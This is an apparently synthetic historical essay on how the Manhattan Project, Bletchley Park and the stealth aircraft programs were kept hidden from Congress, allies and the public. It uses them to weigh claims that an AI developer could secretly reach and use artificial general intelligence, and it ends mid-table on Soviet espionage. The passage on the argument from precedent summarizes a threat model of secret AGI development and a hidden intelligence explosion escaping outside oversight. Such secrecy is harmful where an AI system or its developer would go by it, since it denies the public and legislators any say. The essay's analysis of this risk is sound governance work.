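# Secret Wartime Technology Programs as Precedents for Hidden Capability Jumps

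## Three secret programs and the argument they are used in

Writers on artificial intelligence repeatedly cite three large, secret American and British programs from the Second World War and the Cold War as evidence that a single AI developer could make a large advance before anyone outside noticed. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, the codebreaking center at Bletchley Park in England read enemy radio messages, and an American program developed stealth aircraft, which radar can barely detect. Each produced a major military capability that most legislators, some allies and the public learned of only after it worked.

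A *hidden capability jump* is a large, usable advance in what an organization can do that outsiders do not know about while the organization is making or using it. The definition specifies a usable advance because the idea behind it may already be public. The idea of an atomic bomb, for example, was never much of a secret. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the *New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of large fission explosions in April 1939. Outsiders did not know that one government had paid to develop the bomb and made it work.

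Stealth aircraft looked like a sudden jump only to people who first saw the finished airplane. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021), by the historian Peter Westwick, traces the stealth aircraft of the 1970s to two decades of small gains, which began in the 1950s when the US Air Force started paying for serious research on how radar waves scatter off objects.

The four *outside groups* are adversaries, allies, the legislature and the public. They need separate treatment because a program can stay secret from one group but not another. Nearly all of Congress was unaware of the Manhattan Project while Soviet agents were passing its documents to Moscow. A country can also belong to two groups at once. The Soviet Union was an American ally at the time, and Ord points out that its agents sent the stolen papers home through the same airfield that handled official American aid.

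### The three programs

The Manhattan Project was the American program to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. It relied on fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, which two chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938. For about three years the US government spent little on the idea, about $15 million in total. According to the US Energy Department's official history, Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District on August 13, 1942, and put Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, in charge on September 17, and President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on December 28. Over the next three years the program spent more than a hundred times as much as it had in the previous three.

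Ord puts the total cost at $1.83 billion through August 1945, and Gosling at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. At the peak, in June 1944, a little over 125,000 people worked on the project, almost one American in a thousand. Few of them were physicists. About 60 percent of the money went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where huge plants separated the rare form of uranium needed for a bomb. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, received 4 percent.

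Bletchley Park, an estate in Buckinghamshire, was the wartime headquarters of the Government Code and Cypher School, the British agency that broke foreign ciphers. From 1939 to 1945 its main job was to read the radio traffic of Germany and its partners, much of it encrypted with the Enigma family of cipher machines. The British called the intelligence they got from high-level enemy ciphers *Ultra*.

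Smith (2021), in *Bletchley Park and Big Science*, describes an operation closer to a factory than to the few eccentric geniuses of popular accounts. The mathematician Alan Turing designed an electromechanical machine, the Bombe, to attack Enigma, and his colleague Gordon Welchman improved it. By 1945 the agency had about 200 Bombes in Britain, and each needed at least ten operators to run around the clock. Smith counts 8,955 people at Bletchley Park in January 1945. Bletchley Park's online exhibit on Google Arts & Culture, *The women of Bletchley Park*, gives nearly 10,000 for that year, three quarters of them women. Roughly 10,000 more worked for the listening stations that supplied the raw messages. The total cost is unknown because several ministries shared the bills and disguised some of them. Smith traced nearly £12 million and regards that as a fraction of the true sum.

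Stealth was a peacetime program of the Cold War, so a wartime emergency cannot explain its secrecy. That gives it special weight in the argument, because a skeptic can attribute the secrecy of the other two programs to the censorship and habit of obedience that came with total war.

The program began in 1974. DARPA's *Stealth*, an account by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, traces it to a study that year of Soviet air defenses and to war games in which NATO struggled to stop a Soviet invasion through Germany. DARPA and the Air Force wanted American aircraft to get 10 times closer to Soviet radar before it detected them. Detection distance grows with the fourth root of an aircraft's *radar cross section*, the area that measures how large the aircraft appears to radar, so this required cutting the cross section by a factor of 10,000.

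Lockheed's test aircraft, Have Blue, first flew at Groom Lake, Nevada, on December 1, 1977, according to Ponder's *December 1st is an historic day for "stealth" fighters*, a US Air Force page. Its successor, the F-117 fighter, took 31 months from go-ahead to first flight. Lockheed built 59 F-117s at $42.6 million each, or about $2.5 billion for the fleet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth*. The F-117 became operational in October 1983, according to DARPA's timeline. The Pentagon did not admit the aircraft existed until November 1988.

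### Classification, clearance and compartments

All three programs used the same basic tools. *Classification* is a government's formal decision to restrict a piece of information. The United States has three ordinary levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. *Clearance* is a government's official decision, after investigating a person, to give him or her access to secret information. A person who has it is *cleared*. Bletchley Park used the word "indoctrinated" for people who had been told the true source of the intelligence. Clearance is slow and expensive. For stealth work, Westwick reports, an investigation could take weeks or months and cost tens of thousands of dollars, and meanwhile the company paid an employee who could not yet do the work.

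*Compartmentalization* means giving workers only the information their own tasks require, even if they hold a clearance. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) credits the Manhattan Project with pioneering or refining the practice and, in several respects, with setting the template for later secret programs. Bletchley Park separated work by building. Hut 6 deciphered German army and air force messages and Hut 3 translated and interpreted them, but Hut 3 staff could not enter Hut 6. Smith explains the reasoning as being that people cannot divulge secrets they do not know.

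The Manhattan Project could stay secret with 125,000 workers because compartments limited what each of them knew. Many learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. The risk of a leak depends on how many people know the secret, and the size of the payroll is a poor guide to that number. Compartments offer much less protection against a disloyal person whose job gives them access to secrets. John Cairncross, a translator at Bletchley Park, had authorized access to decrypted messages and passed them to Moscow.

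The United States later added a stricter category, the *special access program*, a defense program whose secrecy rules go beyond ordinary classification and whose existence may itself be secret. Collier (2026), in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth*, quotes the Pentagon's 1972 regulation, which generally required officials to leave research unclassified unless it produced "an unusually significant scientific 'breakthrough'" that other nations did not know about and that helped American security. That comes close to an official definition of a hidden capability jump. Stealth began at Confidential, the lowest classification level, and the Pentagon moved it into a special access program in 1976, as the work became serious.

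### The argument from precedent

Writers on AI use these cases to argue that a closed group can make a large advance, that outsiders can stay ignorant of it for years, and that the insiders therefore decide among themselves questions that concern everyone.

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 essay from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. The essay predicts that the first such system will stay secret for some months, known only to a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff, while the company uses it to speed up its own research. It compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid the work from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding, and where a small number of physicists satisfied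 themselves that the first test would not ignite the atmosphere. Another essay, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, rates a secret *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research, as "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". Both arguments require only a few months of secrecy, not years.

The historical record best supports the claim about closed groups. *Secret Innovation*, a study of research inside government, offers a theory of why secrecy might help. It models a manager who will not approve trial work on a risky idea because failure would be politically damaging. Researchers who can work in secret run the trial anyway, though this puts a greater burden on them, and return with evidence that the idea is viable. But the model covers only early testing and prototyping. Also, none of the three programs worked from secret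 knowledge alone. The Berlin chemists published their discovery of fission, Polish codebreakers had already attacked Enigma with machines, and stealth designers took a central piece of theory from Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist who had published it openly in Russian. In each case a closed group finished something that other people had started, and an alert outsider had more information than the phrase "closed group" suggests.

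The claim that outsiders stay ignorant is true of some groups but not others. Soviet officials knew about stealth by 1975, largely from American trade magazines. The British government, America's closest ally, learned of the F-117 in late 1985. Collier writes that only eight members of Congress knew of the stealth programs before oversight widened.

The last step in the argument is that when outsiders don't know, insiders decide. Gosling describes this happening and approves of it, calling secrecy a blessing in disguise because it let Groves and his superiors act with "little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". Even among the people who knew, only a small fraction decided. In 1941 Roosevelt reserved atomic policy for a small high-level committee, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush told the atomic scientists not to consider or suggest policy at all. Ord thinks this was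 a large mistake, since much of the most insightful thinking about atomic policy came from the scientists. But secrecy doesn't fully explain why insiders made the decisions. A president at war chooses weapons and targets without asking Congress, and probably would have done so here even if every member had known about the bomb.

### How long secrecy holds, and who decides

The argument runs together two questions that have different answers. One is how long a secret lasts. The other is who makes the decisions.

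Ord and the AI Futures Project draw different lessons from the same history, but they can both be right, because Ord is writing about rivals and the AI Futures Project about citizens and their representatives. A secret can leak to a foreign intelligence service without giving voters any say. Ord looks at Soviet spying and guesses that key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, within roughly two months to two years. A leading AI group would then have almost no head start to use for making its system safe. The AI Futures Project accepts that the spying succeeded and expects the Chinese government to find out about AGI too, but it worries that the American public and most of the American government will not.

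Disclosing a program's existence also does not give outsiders control over decisions about it. Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced the existence of stealth in 1980, but the Pentagon withheld the cost of the B-2 stealth bomber from most of Congress for years afterward. Lawmakers began receiving regular information about the program only after they wrote reporting requirements into defense legislation in the late 1980s. Ultra was the reverse case, because it informed wartime decisions long before the public learned of it in 1974.

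Ord, who has drawn lessons from the atomic bomb's development, warns against relying on it too heavily as a precedent. He describes the history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", which can help in spotting dangers but can't serve as a map. In 2022 he listed the differences: no total war was under way, the new technologies were not weapons, and the developers might be companies or open academic groups instead of rival governments. The point about weapons has since weakened. Collier cites a Pentagon budget request for fiscal year 2027 of $58.5 billion for AI and the command systems linked to it.

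Another problem is that writers choose these three programs because they succeeded and because governments eventually opened the files. Five powers worked on an atomic bomb during the war, which Ord treats as something close to a natural experiment, and secrecy does not explain their different results. The German war office had a secret nuclear project from the spring of 1939, but by Gosling's account Germany ended the war little nearer to a bomb than at the start.

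## How the Manhattan Project was paid for without Congress knowing

The US Constitution lets the government spend only money that Congress has appropriated, or approved by law. An appropriations act lists sums under headings, and a department has considerable freedom in how it spends the money under each one. From 1939 to early 1944, the people running the atomic program used that freedom to pay for uranium research, and then for whole factories, with money Congress had voted for broader purposes. When the costs outgrew those sources, they told seven members of Congress what the money was for and asked them to get the rest passed without a debate.

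### Money that Congress had already voted

In late 1939 laboratories at several American universities were studying uranium, and the work clearly needed federal money to make progress. Officials felt little urgency, partly because of isolationist feeling and the small likelihood of success, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Early Government Support* (2014). The government's first uranium committee needed so little that it could be housed in the Bureau of Standards, a national physics laboratory that Congress had set up in 1901. Pry (2010) points out in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, a history for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that Congress had therefore unknowingly made the committee possible.

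*Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official US history from the National Counterintelligence Center, reports that the committee moved to the National Defense Research Committee in June 1940. In November 1941 the work passed to the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime science agency that Vannevar Bush ran. Neither move required a vote on uranium. On October 9, 1941, President Roosevelt told Bush to find out what a bomb would cost and indicated that he would find the money himself, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). Finding the money became much simpler when the United States entered the war two months later.

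Roosevelt renewed his approval of the project in a short note to Bush on March 11, 1942, and asked for "absolute secrecy". The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read the note as an order to hide even the project's existence. A budget line naming the project would have broken that order.

The Army took over the project in the summer of 1942 and at first paid for it from a heading called "Engineer Service, Army", which funded the Corps of Engineers. Groves later wrote, in a passage that Pry quotes, that the plans changed too quickly for regular budgeting, so the War Department allocated money it already had on an "as required" basis. A second heading, "Expediting Production", became the other main source, and together the two supplied most of the project's money up to July 1945. Neither heading was exactly false, since the Corps was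 building factories meant to produce weapons, but a member of Congress who read them would have had no reason to think of anything except barracks, roads and munitions.

### Seven members learn the purpose

By early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for fiscal year 1945, which began in July 1944, and that was too much to take from existing funds. Until then Groves had applied compartmentalization to Congress as strictly as to his own workers, and he wanted nobody to have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position". Now he had to let a few legislators know, because money was the one thing the project could not get without Congress. A self-funded organization would not have needed to tell them.

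Roosevelt ordered a briefing for the leaders of both parties. On February 18, 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff General George Marshall and Bush met Sam Rayburn, the Democratic Speaker of the House, in his office. John McCormack, the majority leader, and Joseph Martin, the Republican minority leader, joined them. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Stimson reviewed the project's history, its cost so far and the estimated cost of finishing it. Bush explained the science and how destructive a bomb was likely to be, and Marshall described its possible place in Allied strategy. The congressmen promised their full support.

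They also agreed on a method, which Groves later described. The War Department would tell Rayburn in advance how it would insert the project's requests in the appropriations bill, and Rayburn would tell McCormack and Martin. The three would then assure a few appropriators that they had discussed the matter with Stimson and Marshall, and ask the appropriators to let those items pass without questions. Other members would hear only the most general reasons for the special treatment.

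In June, Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators: Alben Barkley and Wallace White, the majority and minority leaders, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the senior Democrat and Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee. Major General George Richards, the War Department's budget officer, took Marshall's place. Stimson recorded that the senators were "very much impressed" and promised to keep silent and to prevent public discussion.

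The best-known recent account of what followed is by Catie Edmondson, who covers Congress for the *New York Times*. The paper put it on the front page in January 2024 and presented it as the solution to a little-known puzzle. Barton Bernstein, an emeritus professor at Stanford who has written several books on Cold War and nuclear history, sharply criticized it, arguing that she had reported mostly what historians already knew, made a number of errors and ignored decades of scholarship. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024), a blog post that quotes him at length, agrees with him. He is right at least that the main story was not new, since Groves had described the House briefing in 1962.

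In Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Edmondson says Congress approved $800 million for the project in 1944, listed under "expediting production". This was more than the minimum the project's leaders had forecast. The committee's report on the bill covered it with a paragraph about giving the armed forces modern equipment. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no real discussion of the bill's contents. One senator objected to a provision, but only because he thought it had nothing to do with military spending.

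The leaders and the War Department also avoided putting the arrangement in writing. One senator was invited to the June briefing by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Even so, one of the seven seems to have talked. Rayburn later told a historian that he had caught a congressman from the briefing speaking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn took the reporter aside and said that a good American would keep the story out of print, and it never appeared. If Rayburn remembered correctly, the secret depended that day on the goodwill of a journalist who had made no promise to keep it.

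### What the other members heard

Nobody could hide the building sites, because thousands of families lived near them and contractors were competing for scarce workers. People wrote to their representatives, and members of Congress started asking questions well before its leaders were briefed. The most awkward questions came from members whose job was to look for waste.

Senator Harry Truman of Missouri chaired a committee that investigated wartime contracts. In 1943 his inquiries reached Hanford, a plant near Pasco, Washington, that would make plutonium for atomic bombs. On June 17, Stimson telephoned Truman and told him that the plant was part of "a very important secret development". Truman cut him short and said that if Stimson thought it was all right, "that's all I need to know". HISTORY.com's *FDR's secretary of war stifles Truman's inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (2009) presents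 this as instant, patriotic understanding. Truman did drop the inquiry, and he learned what the plant was for only after he became president.

Other evidence suggests that the committee was harder to deter than its chairman. Late in 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist announced that the committee was about to investigate a "half-a-billion dollar" War Department project in Washington State, and the Office of Censorship had to get the item withdrawn. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, recalled that the committee had once "made up its mind" to visit Pasco. The War Department refused permission, and Stimson had to exchange letters with the committee about it.

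In the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* of February 25, 1945, Patterson told Stimson that it was "a constant problem" to get money from Congress while keeping the project secret. About 120,000 people worked at the sites, he wrote, and the project had "an air of mystery", so members of Congress were bound to talk about it among themselves. They had heard rumors of great waste and expensive housing, and they were growing restless about the project's size and cost, and about being told nothing official about its nature.

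By Patterson's account, knowledge of the project in Congress went beyond the seven members usually said to have known. He wrote that he and Marshall had testified from time to time, in closed session and off the record, to the House subcommittee on military appropriations. They had mentioned the project "in a general way" and explained that it was the reason for the large sums under Corps of Engineers and Expediting Production. About two weeks before the memorandum, Patterson and Richards had asked the House subcommittee on deficiencies (requests for money beyond the regular budget) to transfer other Army funds into Expediting Production. They said openly that the Manhattan District needed the money, and when members asked how much it had spent so far, they answered $1.2 billion. They declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee showed no sign of opposing the request.

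A middle group in Congress knew that a vast secret project existed, roughly what it had cost, and which budget headings its money came from. They allowed the funding without knowing what the project was making.

Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the Appropriations Committee, inspected military sites at his own expense. Edmondson found in Thomas's memoir that Engel grew suspicious of Oak Ridge because he could not visit it. War Department officials talked him out of a trip in late 1943. On February 23, 1945, he wrote Stimson an angry letter, which Wellerstein reproduces. Engel repeated what he had heard, that James Conant, the president of Harvard, and other scientists had sold Roosevelt a scheme for "breaking down the atom", and that a barrel of the product could destroy Berlin and "keep it burning for a year". He called such statements fantastic, but apart from the details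 about the barrel and the year, they were fairly close to the truth. Engel threatened to fight the War Department's budget and air the rumors in public unless someone told him the secret.

The next day Patterson and Groves met Engel in the office of John Taber, a senior Republican on the same committee. Richard Wigglesworth, another member, was also there. Patterson first reproached Engel for dictating such a letter to a stenographer. He then told the three congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project, but that Bush vouched for it, the country's most capable industrial companies were running the work, and it was the Army's most important project. Engel answered that he had a duty to find out what the public's money was buying and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

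Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendly to the War Department, suggested a compromise in which Patterson would show Engel a rough breakdown of the project's spending on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Patterson recommended this to Stimson and needed a quick answer because the House was due to debate the deficiency request that Wednesday. He also proposed that the congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives to tour the main sites. Stimson and Taber then persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor by promising that he could see some of the project's outside installations.

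Stimson and Groves concluded that more members would soon make demands, and on April 10 they went to Oak Ridge to prepare "for future trouble with Congressmen". Roosevelt died two days later, which delayed the members' tour until Truman approved it. In May five members of the House Appropriations Committee spent two days there: Clarence Cannon, the chairman, George Mahon, Buell Snyder, Taber and Engel. Groves and the district engineer guided them. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, they came home convinced that the government had spent the money well and ready to support the next year's request. Groves claimed that they even asked whether Oak Ridge needed more. Edmondson advises caution with Groves's recollections, and she found no record of what Engel thought. No group of senators visited any site until after Japan surrendered.

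### Why members went along

The war made the spending much easier to hide. Members of Congress were used to voting for things the Army could not describe, and the press had agreed to a voluntary censorship code. A member who protested also risked appearing to help the enemy.

The rest depended on whom members trusted. Rayburn and his colleagues had the standing to tell the Appropriations Committee to leave certain lines alone, and since the briefings had included Republicans, neither party had a reason to attack the other over the money. Marshall's reputation mattered almost as much. Senator Millard Tydings recalled in 1947 that Marshall had once asked the committee for a billion dollars and requested that nobody ask what it was for, and that the members had asked in reply whether a billion would be enough. The story was probably embellished in retelling. But Stimson clearly understood the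 effect of Marshall's reputation, and wrote in his diary that he was disappointed Marshall could not come to the Senate briefing.

The War Department also worked out what would satisfy its critics. Engel complained about waste, so officials could answer him with figures for roads and housing, and later with a guided tour, without telling him what the factories were for. It would have been much harder to satisfy a member who asked whether the United States ought to be building such a weapon, but only seven members had been told enough to ask that.

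The appropriations committees could check, up to a point, whether a road had cost too much. The greatest loss of oversight was that they could not ask whether the bomb was worth more than the tanks or aircraft the same money would have bought, or whether the project's own rules were slowing it down. The physicist Leo Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because people with two halves of an answer worked in different compartments. He may have exaggerated, and Groves believed that the rule made people more efficient. But Congress heard this question about the management of a $2 billion program only after the program had finished. The arrangement also did not bring the seven leaders back when the project's purpose changed. Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* recounts that by the first test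 in July 1945, the danger of a German bomb had faded and Japan had become the target.

### Whether seven members could consent for the rest

Pry thinks historians have been unfair to Congress. He calls it a myth that Congress played no role, and he argues that the project could not have happened without the handful of congressional leaders who financed and protected it. He cites Bush, who argued in 1949 that a small-town lawyer who wins a seat in Congress cannot judge physics but has learned to judge people. Congress put billions into the bomb because its members trusted their leaders, who trusted Stimson.

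This argument has considerable merit. Legislators routinely rely on better-informed colleagues. The seven came from both parties and both chambers, knew the money was for a bomb of enormous power, and could have refused it. The members in Patterson's closed sessions also made a choice of a kind, since they knew he was withholding something and voted for the money anyway. Congress took back its normal role within months of Hiroshima.

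The timing weakens the argument considerably. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants in December 1942, almost fourteen months before Rayburn heard about them. The four senators heard in June 1944, when the project's workforce was at its peak. A refusal at that point would have meant abandoning half-built factories in the middle of a war. Everything the leaders knew about the project also came from the people asking for the money, and they had promised not to discuss it with anyone who might have told them something different. Rayburn had never heard of Bush before the briefing, and Thomas had never come across the word "fission".

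Wellerstein argues that the project's leaders feared Congress more than Germany in one respect, because Congress could have cut off the money or forced a public debate, whereas German knowledge of the project probably could not have stopped it. Keeping the secret from Germany was a much better reason to tell few people than avoiding a vote they might lose, but the two motives are hard to separate because both called for the same precautions. Engel, for example, already knew the gist of the secret from rumor, so refusing to confirm it protected the budget much more than the secret. But if he had carried out his threat to repeat the rumors on the House floor, Germany could have read them too.

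The seven leaders did consent to the spending, so accounts in which Congress knew nothing are wrong. It is harder to say that Congress as a whole consented, because most members voted for headings that the War Department had chosen to hide what the money was for, and the leaders who knew had agreed to discourage questions from the others. The method continued after the war. Edmondson cites the journalist Tim Weiner, who argues in *Blank Check* that the 1944 line was the first piece of the "black budget", the American defense and intelligence spending that the government hides under other names.

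The Carl Albert Center's *The Legislative History of the Atomic Bomb Development* (1944), an archive record filed under what appears to be the date of the Senate briefing, describes a later letter to Groves from Thomas, one of the seven. Thomas was assembling a history for the Library of Congress, and he asked Groves for a statement that would help him answer how the project could have spent so much money without the knowledge of Congress.

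## Leaks, spies and deduction in the Manhattan Project

The arrangement with Congress hid what the money was for. Hiding the physics was harder, because physicists had published much of it before any government took charge. During 1939 and 1940 they argued about whether to stop publishing, and from 1942 the Army built a security system around what was still secret. Even so, workers and reporters talked carelessly, spies passed on documents, and at least one Soviet physicist worked out what the Americans were doing from what they had stopped publishing.

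### Physicists stop publishing

In 1933, while living in Britain, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that set off more reactions. He saw its military use at once and transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. According to Ord, only one other person, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, had the idea before 1939. After news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all had the same idea within about a week. Szilard had meant to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him.

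In March 1939 Szilard and Fermi, working separately at Columbia University, confirmed that fission releases about two neutrons for each one absorbed, which is enough to keep a chain reaction going. Fermi wanted to publish, but according to the Department of Energy, Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Edward Teller did not. They enlisted the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, and leading American and British physicists agreed to hold their results back. Joliot-Curie refused. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's own account of the project, suggests he refused because one American letter had already gone to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, before everyone had joined the agreement. Ord's simpler explanation is that Fermi and Joliot-Curie wanted to publish their own hard-won discoveries. Bohr disliked secrecy on principle and thought science should stand above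 national disputes.

Joliot-Curie's team published in *Nature* on March 18 and April 22, and the second paper showed there were enough neutrons for a chain reaction. This one laboratory's refusal defeated the whole agreement, and publication continued freely for about another year.

The war in Europe made scientists more willing to withhold fission research. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed about fission, and most scientists cooperated with it. Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold his results on graphite, which slows neutrons and so makes a reactor possible, and Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold an article containing the idea behind the plutonium bomb. The historian Spencer Weart judges that this self-censorship took more than a year to become fairly complete after the first attempt in the spring of 1939.

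By then, besides the discovery of fission and the French papers, Soviet physicists had published on graphite and heavy water, and an American team had announced neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. One of the most useful papers was by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany working in Birmingham, who gave a method for calculating a *critical mass*, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian explains that Peierls and Otto Frisch used this paper as the basis of a secret memorandum telling the British government that a bomb needed kilograms of uranium, not tons. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the same paper and arrived at 10 kilograms, but they never published the figure because Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941.

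Few readers used this material. Ord notes that Soviet physicists benefited somewhat from the neptunium article, but they found it only three years after it appeared, when their spies had drawn their attention to plutonium.

### What the missing papers revealed

According to Ord, the Soviets realized in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals. The physicist Georgy Flerov, who had been urging colleagues and officials without success to restart nuclear research, also noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that there was a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin about it.

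Readers who weren't physicists could also notice the secrecy. TIME reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, American scientific publications were under voluntary censorship, and the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

This kind of deduction could establish that a project existed, but not which method the Americans had chosen or how far they had got. Its influence on Soviet policy is also uncertain. According to a review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books, Flerov's letter alone probably would not have made a difference. By Holloway's account, Stalin signed a directive on September 28, 1942, to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible, after receiving intelligence about German work on one. Ord sees no obvious way the Americans could have avoided revealing the project through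 their silence in the journals. They could have published harmless papers under famous names, but that would have taken time from the people the project needed most.

After the war, Soviet readers compared two printings of the Smyth Report (*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*) and noticed that the second lacked a sentence about a problem that can shut a reactor down.

### Compartments in practice

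Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". The Manhattan District's rules put employees in small teams that could not inspect one another's work or discuss it. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the Army extended this from laboratories to almost everything the project did. District staff divided up plant blueprints so that no one person could learn much about the whole. They told manufacturers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and plant managers spread their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at one Oak Ridge plant received a plausible but false explanation of what the plant made.

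The rules for sharing information between laboratories were just as detailed. In June 1943 Groves met Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory that worked on reactors. They agreed that the two sites would exchange only information that helped the work at both. They named the people who could take part and ruled out some subjects, including the schedule for the bomb. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

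Many scientists hated compartmentalization. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after about a month and complained that the policy meant doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". Compton had asked in December 1942 for more people to be exempt. Even Groves's own scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the rules for Chicago and Los Alamos might prove too strict. Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions of the project, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself.

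Szilard, who had led the campaign for secrecy in 1939, became one of the fiercest critics of compartmentalization. His positions were consistent because he had wanted to keep results from Germany, while compartmentalization kept them from his colleagues. He also said significant matters gradually leaked through anyway. Most of the staff had accepted the policy by early 1944. In September 1945, James Franck, a German-born physicist at Chicago, conceded that the officers had needed to be unrelenting, but said the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

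### Careless talk and the newspapers

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the project's own classified history, the *Manhattan District History*, records that security staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943 onward. Most of these leaks seem to have been accidental. Staff also took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material, and investigated about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage.

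The figure counts investigations, so it includes false alarms. Several Protestant ministers in the South alarmed security officers by preaching about the energy in uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that Oak Ridge was separating. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless religious pamphlet. Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Leaked 1500 Times During World War II* describes more serious cases. An engineer carrying secret papers to Oak Ridge left them in New York's Penn Station while he telephoned his wife. A colleague found them at the information booth, and the company fired the engineer. In March 1945 a naval lieutenant wondered aloud at a dinner party when the United States would use the atomic bomb, and added that several thousand people in Tennessee were working on it. He told investigators that nobody had given him the secret. He had attended a Harvard lecture in 1942,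 read technical magazines, and guessed the rest because something big was obviously going on in Tennessee.

The Office of Censorship ran the voluntary press code without any power to fine or prosecute. In February 1943, Vannevar Bush proposed that the code cover atomic energy. Groves and the Army's intelligence chief hesitated because editors could also learn from a list of forbidden subjects what mattered. Nathaniel Howard, a former newspaper editor at the Office of Censorship, persuaded them that there was no other way. On June 28, 1943, the office asked every editor and broadcaster in the country to avoid mentioning atomic fission, cyclotrons and a list of elements that included plutonium, whose discovery physicists had not announced.

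Newspapers near Oak Ridge and Hanford could print local news, because complete silence about thousands of new neighbors would have looked odd. The Army tried to keep Los Alamos out of the press altogether. District staff read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines, looking for accidental disclosures.

Late in 1943, around the time of the *Washington Post* item about Hanford, several Tennessee papers quoted the head of the state's draft board as saying that the Clinton Engineer Works, the official name for the Oak Ridge site, was secretly making a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship got this report withdrawn too, before it had spread far.

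*The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), applies its title to an article in the *Cleveland Press* of March 13, 1944. The columnist John Raper had returned from a vacation in New Mexico with a story about a "Forbidden City" called Los Alamos. He wrote that it held five or six thousand people under armed guard, that Oppenheimer directed it, that no mechanic could finish a piece of work he had started, and that people nearby had heard huge explosions. He also repeated local theories about its purpose, the most interesting of which, he thought, was a beam that would stop the engines of German aircraft in flight.

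Groves kept other papers from picking up the story, and the Office of Censorship stopped *Time* from running a related one. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties. The Army's commander at Los Alamos reported that his security chief thought nobody could have prevented the leak. Raper had apparently combined gossip from Santa Fe with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*.

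Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* reproduces part of Groves's memoir, in which he recalled that potentially the most damaging breach was a radio program about the possibility of an atomic explosion. As far as he could find out, it attracted no particular interest.

None of these leaks exposed the project, partly because each contained only a small piece of it and censors usually stopped a second reporter from adding another. Raper's article mentioned the place, the director and the explosions but not uranium, while the sermons mentioned uranium but not a weapon. The lieutenant had put all of it together, but his audience was a group of dinner guests. Wellerstein also gives luck a good deal of credit, since an enemy looking for the pieces could have found them. Some Americans did find them, and History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper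 Divulged the Manhattan Project* cites his view that the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington before Hiroshima.

### What the spies passed, and when

Soviet spies did far more damage than careless talk. According to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, less than 0.1 percent of the project's employees spied for the Soviet Union, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

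| Date | Source | Information |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | John Cairncross | Summary of the British MAUD report |
| March 1943 | Probably Klaus Fuchs | Reactors can run on unenriched uranium and produce plutonium, which can fuel a bomb |
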